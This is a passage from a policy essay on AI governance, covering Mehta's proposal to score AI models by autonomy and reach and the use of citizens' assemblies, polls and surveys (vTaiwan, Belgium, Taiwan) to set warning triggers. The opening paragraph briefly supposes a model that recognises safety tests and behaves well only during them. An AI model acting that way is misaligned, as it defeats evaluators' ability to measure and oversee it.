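Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness. In the example, Model X needs 412 more weighted hours to reach 1,000, and the company could get them from about 1,370 extra hours of testing by its own testers, without admitting another outsider. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat old tests, which would help. A model could also earn a high robustness score by recognising safety tests and behaving well only during them.

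A deeper flaw is that the proposal scores each model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, which always gets 1. If a rival released an agent twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's autonomy score would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43, and the model would leave the strictest tier without having changed. If every company's agents became more autonomous together, none of their scores would rise. This moving scale would hide the shared build-up the system is supposed to detect, although Mehta regards the scale as an advantage. The industry index also uses benchmark trends and tests for dangerous capabilities, which would catch some of what the scores miss, but a fixed scale would catch more.

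Banks gamed their own risk models in similar ways. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of the standard one. Mehta proposes similar safeguards: standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of the company's score beside the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting.

Mehta acknowledges other limits to the comparison with banking. Auditors can check a bank's accounts against one another, but no such accounts exist for AI capability. AI changes in weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to failing banks in a crisis, but nobody could do the equivalent for a misaligned system that had spread. The American agencies Mehta suggests as hosts have no power to demand reports. A government with that power might misuse it, for instance by punishing companies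 out of favour, so Mehta would limit how officials can use the data and make the law expire unless legislators renew it.

The scheme would also leave companies some influence over the definitions. Mehta wants developers to help set thresholds because they know the systems best and are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. To stop companies from dominating, the panels would include other groups, officials would disclose private meetings with them, and the regulator would employ its own machine learning experts.

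## Using indicators in citizens' deliberation

A company that sets its own capability threshold also decides how much risk other people will bear. A participatory technology assessment would give those people a say. Cremer and Whittlestone expected lay people to know things that developers don't, such as what a system is like to use, and thought the errors of a varied group would partly cancel out. They did not specify a format for the meeting and suggested that governments, research groups or AI companies could run it.

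### From a sign to a meeting

Suppose experts consider it a warning sign of election manipulation when most voters can no longer tell a campaign's chatbot from a person. When tests show this has happened, the election regulator invites 50 people chosen by lottery. They question campaigners, developers and researchers, then decide whether campaigns must label their bots. The regulator has to adopt their decision or explain publicly why it won't.

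The same meeting could be a formality. The regulator might already have drafted the rule, invited only developers to speak, or promised only to read the report. To tell the difference, one can ask whether the participants were free to reach a conclusion the organisers disliked, and what would have happened if they had. Agreement with the government proves little either way, because well-informed people may think the government is right.

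Organisers can choose among several formats.

| Format | Usual size and length | Result | Use with an indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 150 people, several weekends | Agreed recommendations | Choosing the target event and the trigger |
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 25 people, a few days | A verdict on one question | Deciding what to do about one sign |
| Deliberative poll | Several hundred people, a day or a weekend | Opinions before and after discussion | Testing whether a wider public would accept a trigger |
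| Online consultation | Hundreds or thousands of people, over weeks | Statements and votes on them | Collecting ideas for target events |

A panel's size matters most when a small group has a lot at stake. If 5 per cent of the population does a certain kind of work, a randomly chosen jury of 12 has a 54 per cent chance of including none of them (0.95¹²). For an assembly of 100, the chance is 0.6 per cent. An online consultation can be far larger and still miss them, because people choose whether to take part.

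Organisers can also combine formats. Austria's climate assembly met over six weekends in 2022 and drew on five online discussions held on the software Polis, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis discussions.

### What became of vTaiwan

Cremer and Whittlestone's example of success was vTaiwan, a process for discussing proposed laws online and in person. Taiwanese civic hackers built it in 2015, after protesters occupied government buildings over a trade agreement with China. The evidence came from *vTaiwan*, a 2018 paper by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues. One co-author, Audrey Tang, was then Taiwan's digital minister and one of the project's main advocates.

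MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) explains how the online part worked. On Polis, people post short statements and vote on other people's, but can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and shows everyone where the groups agree. In a discussion about Uber, the group opposed to the company was about twice as large as the group in favour. Participants began writing statements that might appeal to both groups, and seven won almost universal support. Tang took these seven into talks with Uber and taxi drivers, and the government adopted rules along similar lines.

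One way to find such statements is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 200 people oppose Uber and 100 support it. A statement that wins 95 per cent of opponents and 20 per cent of supporters gets 70 per cent of all votes and scores 0.19 (0.95 × 0.20). One that wins 68 per cent of each group gets slightly fewer votes but scores 0.46 (0.68 × 0.68). After a warning, a method like this could find responses that both sceptics and worried people accept. It can also favour vague statements, such as one of the seven Uber statements, that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, which hardly anyone would oppose.

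Another case shows that agreement can have little effect. In the spring of 2016, about 450 people took a few weeks to settle a dispute over online alcohol sales that had lasted about four years. The government sent parliament a bill based on their proposals, but a new administration then took office and withdrew it along with all other pending bills.

By August 2018, vTaiwan had listed 26 cases on its website and reported that 80 per cent had led to "decisive government action". Tang acknowledged in a conversation transcribed by archive.tw (2020) that the number had hardly changed by January 2020. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create vTaiwan, later said that it had not been used for any major decision since 2018, and that legislators didn't take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt its recommendations. Noveck quotes Hsu in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after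 all?* and compares vTaiwan with Madrid's platform, where residents submitted 28,000 proposals and one became policy.

vTaiwan's activity stopped after 2019 as members left, officials turned to other channels and the pandemic began, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*. The process had therefore largely halted by the time Cremer and Whittlestone's paper praising it appeared. Volunteers revived it in 2023. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes five to seven active contributors, about 50 participants at each event, and no direct government support.

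By 2018 the Taiwanese government's own platform, Join, had nearly five million users, while 200,000 people had taken part in vTaiwan. If a petition on Join gets 5,000 signatures, the ministry concerned has to respond. It can refuse the request, but it must give reasons.

### Panels and polls on AI

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI from February to April 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. Its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel and chose the subject. Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that 16,000 invitations went out for 60 places. The organisers set aside about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 24.

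Over three weekends, the participants tried 15 uses of AI, chose their own themes, questioned experts and approved nine messages. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested a robot tax as one way to pay for training. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) explains that the organisers asked for visions rather than recommendations because technical advice might quickly become obsolete. Asking for visions also made the results easy to ignore. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met, and one organiser told Democracy Technologies that the panel was not meant to replace legislators.

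Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that the panel served to build support for existing policy. They watched the sessions and found that the more than 40 experts included no trade unionists or critics from digital rights groups. The organisers thought participants had become too negative about AI and changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. These are serious faults, but Petit and Oleart's argument that the panel's conclusions largely matched EU policy is less convincing. The citizens called monopolies in AI unsustainable, and Press Club Brussels noted that their worries about deepfakes and the environment went beyond what EU policy covered.

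On a five-point scale, the participants' average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, and their trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. The organisers took this to confirm that citizens' panels transform people's attitudes. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the participants learned something reassuring or just heard reassuring speakers. The fall in concern about jobs is odd, because their report lists unemployment and lost pay among the risks and cites an estimate that 7 per cent of jobs will disappear. If three weekends can change people's views on jobs this much, the choice of speakers could also change the level of job loss at which they would want the government to act.

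In March 2024, Taiwan held a deliberative poll on a narrower subject, how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that 200,000 random text messages produced 1,760 usable replies, a rate of less than 1 per cent. The poll brought 447 people together online in 44 groups, 12 of them for people who worked in digital industries. They used a Stanford University platform that manages speaking time and prompts quiet participants to speak. One of the four topics was whether to strengthen government supervision or self-regulation by the platforms, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Less than four weeks later, the ministry discussed the results with international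 technology companies.

Tang, the minister at the time, has said that more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it. By Tang's account, the ideas went into an anti-fraud law that passed in July 2024, and scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94 per cent within a year of the law taking effect. According to the ministry's report, however, the participants' views matched a bill that the cabinet had recently proposed, so the poll may have strengthened an existing plan. The advertisements could also have declined for other reasons. In December 2024, vTaiwan's volunteers held their own discussion of the new law because they thought its drafters had paid too little attention to human rights.

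Other exercises had weaker links to government. Britain's People's Panel on AI, a group of eleven randomly chosen people, followed public events around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and made recommendations that nobody had to answer. In the same year the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, ran an online dialogue with OpenAI in which about 1,000 Americans ranked AI risks, and another with Anthropic in which about as many helped to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on those principles. OpenAI also gave $100,000 to a project by vTaiwan and Chatham House, whose participants doubted that developers would take their views seriously. The EPFL AI Center (2025) reports that a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland spent four days on proposals about AI in 2025, after a survey of the region's residents.

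None of these organisers seems to have called a meeting because a warning sign chosen in advance had appeared. Belgium's EU presidency, a summit and a company's grant determined when some of the meetings took place, and Taiwan was responding to fakes and scams that were already common. Cremer and Whittlestone's idea that a warning sign would give citizens a better starting point is therefore untested.

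### What surveys can and can't settle

A government might prefer a survey to a panel because a survey is quicker. In July, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) published the results of a survey of 14,239 people in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They conducted it in December 2025, with at least 2,000 respondents each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

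People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation (about 56 per cent against 44). Preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Respondents favoured safety in all seven countries, although the result in China was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. For AI in the workplace, respondents as a whole had no clear preference between government and company control.

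The experiment shows which way most people lean, but respondents didn't have to say how many jobs were worth how much innovation, so a government can't use the results to decide when to act on an indicator. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than other people did. A panel with too many of them might set a higher trigger, so organisers should balance it by income and occupation as well as by age and region.

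### Choosing the event and the level of risk

Cremer and Whittlestone did not say how citizens could help choose the target event. Organisers could start with an online consultation, asking people which harm from AI they would most want to be warned about. People with a lot at stake would add suggestions, and so would experts, in case the public overlooks an unfamiliar danger. An assembly would then choose the target event from the list.

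For each event on the list, the organisers would have to say who would suffer, how badly, and by what date. Experts could tell the assembly that an event would be hard to detect in advance, but they couldn't remove it from the list. The citizens would decide which harms matter enough to watch for. Machine learning researchers have no special authority on that question, and citizens can answer it without estimating how likely each event is.

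They can also decide how much risk justifies action, without having to think in probabilities. The organisers ask each person how many unnecessary responses they would accept for every one that turned out to be needed. Call the answer k, the cost of each response C, and the loss that a needed response avoids L. For every needed response, the public pays for k + 1 responses and avoids one loss, so it breaks even when

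(k + 1) × C = L

Someone who would accept up to k unnecessary responses for each needed one wants action once the chance that a response is needed reaches 1/(k + 1). This equals C/L, the threshold from the rule for acting on weather warnings. If they would accept four unnecessary responses for each needed one, the threshold is 20 per cent.

People will give different answers, which the organisers have to combine. If five people answer 2, 3, 4, 6 and 50, the average is 13, which would mean acting at a probability of about 7 per cent. The median is 4, which is much less affected by the one extreme answer. The organisers should also publish all the answers, because a panel split between 1 and 20 has not agreed on 4, even if that is its median.

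### A warning for first jobs

The payroll study of young American workers became famous, but nobody had said beforehand what should follow from it. A parliament could decide in advance what should follow from such a study. In a hypothetical example, it commissions an assembly of 100 people, reserves a quarter of the places for people under 26, and promises to vote on the results within 60 days.

On the first weekend, the assembly hears from graduates, apprentices, employers and trade unions. It chooses as its target event a full year in which at least one in five people aged 20 to 25 who have left education is out of work. The assembly defines the event by the harm, without assuming its cause.

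Experts then propose signs. They expect companies to stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, so they suggest comparing how many young people companies hire into the occupations most and least exposed to AI. If E is the number hired into the most exposed occupations and L is the number hired into the least exposed, now and in a base year, the relative fall is

1 − (E now / E base) / (L now / L base)

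If hiring falls from 10,000 to 8,100 a quarter in the most exposed occupations and from 10,000 to 9,000 in the least exposed, the relative fall is 1 − 0.81/0.90, or 10 per cent. A recession that cut both by the same proportion would not change the reading. The experts also publish their disagreements and test the measure on past downturns. They give the assembly these estimates:

| Relative fall, two quarters running | Chance of the event within two years | Time left to act |
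| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12% | 15 months |
| 10% | 30% | 10 months |
| 20% | 65% | 3 months |

The assembly considers a temporary wage subsidy for employers who hire people into their first jobs. It would cost £200 million and take six months to set up. The median participant would accept four unnecessary subsidies for each needed one, which values the harm avoided at £1 billion and justifies the subsidy once the probability that it is needed reaches 20 per cent. A fall of 5 per cent is too weak a sign to meet that threshold, and a fall of 20 per cent comes too late, so the assembly sets the trigger at a fall of 10 per cent. If its members had valued the harm at £2 billion, the threshold would have been 10 per cent, and a fall of 5 per cent would have justified the subsidy on the same expert estimates.

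Requiring two quarters in a row reduces false alarms. If random error alone pushed a reading over the line 10 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would do so in two consecutive quarters only 1 per cent of the time. The requirement also adds a three-month delay. To recover some of that time, the assembly asks the employment ministry to draft the subsidy's rules once the fall has stayed above 5 per cent for two quarters, since drafting takes few resources.

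Parliament approves the plan, and the national statistics office starts publishing the readings on dates fixed a year ahead. The office can get them from payroll tax records, so it doesn't depend on what AI companies disclose. The first five readings are 3, 6, 8, 11 and 13 per cent. The ministry starts drafting after the third, and the subsidy begins after the fifth unless parliament votes to stop it. The minister must explain the decision to parliament and to the assembly, which meets again a year later to compare the estimates with what happened.

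A rise in interest rates that hurt software companies could also trigger the subsidy, even if AI played no part. That wouldn't matter much, because a subsidy for first jobs helps young people whatever is keeping them out of work. The mistake would be more serious if the assembly had chosen a tax on AI instead. How sure people need to be about the cause therefore depends on the response, so the assembly should decide on the response and the required level of certainty together.

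### Speed, cost and influence

AI may change faster than a panel can meet. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would double between six and seven times in two years, making them about 100 times as long. The assembly in this example deliberates before the warning appears, so the response then depends on a statistical release instead of a new debate. The event it chose should also stay relevant longer than one based on a particular model or test score, because people will still care about first jobs when today's AI systems are obsolete. The list of exposed occupations will go out of date, so experts would have to revise it every year and keep the old version for comparison.

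This reply works only for dangers that someone has anticipated. For unanticipated ones, a deliberative poll is quicker. Taiwan's ministry consulted its expert advisers on 6 February 2024, held the poll on 23 March and met the companies on 17 April, a process of just over ten weeks. An AI system already attacking a power grid would not leave even that much time, so officials would have to act first and answer to citizens later.

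Cost is easier to deal with. If the assembly cost £1 million, that would be 0.5 per cent of the subsidy it controls. The same sum would be hard to justify for an indicator that led only to another report. Governments should therefore keep assemblies for a few expensive or divisive decisions and use surveys or small juries for the rest.

The influence of experts is a harder problem. A varied group's errors can cancel out, as Cremer and Whittlestone hoped, only if people make different errors, and a hundred people who have heard the same misleading talk may all make the same one. Unions, employers and AI critics could each choose some of the speakers, and participants could invite others. A better check would be to split the assembly into halves that hear different experts and set their triggers separately. If one half chose 8 per cent and the other 11, parliament could be fairly confident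 in a figure around 10. If they chose 5 and 20, it would know that the speakers had largely determined the result. Experts would still write the menu of signs, so citizens have to choose the event first.

Citizens' panels have often had weak links to parliaments, as with vTaiwan's alcohol bill. Cremer and Whittlestone described this as a continuing challenge, citing Mikko Rask's *The tragedy of citizen deliberation* and a chapter by Gabriele Abels on participatory assessment and the "institutional void", a term for policymaking without settled rules about who decides. The design above deals with part of the problem by having parliament commission the assembly and vote before anyone knows the readings. Legislators may find it easier to agree on a trigger then than after they know which companies it will hurt.

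Some critics think a closer link would be a mistake. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that panels chosen by lottery ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they didn't elect. This is a good reason not to let 100 people spend £200 million by themselves. In the example, they only propose the trigger, and elected representatives adopt it and can stop the subsidy. A later parliament could also repeal the arrangement, as Taiwan's new administration dropped the alcohol bill. A democracy has to allow this, but the statistics office would still be publishing the readings when parliament voted for repeal.
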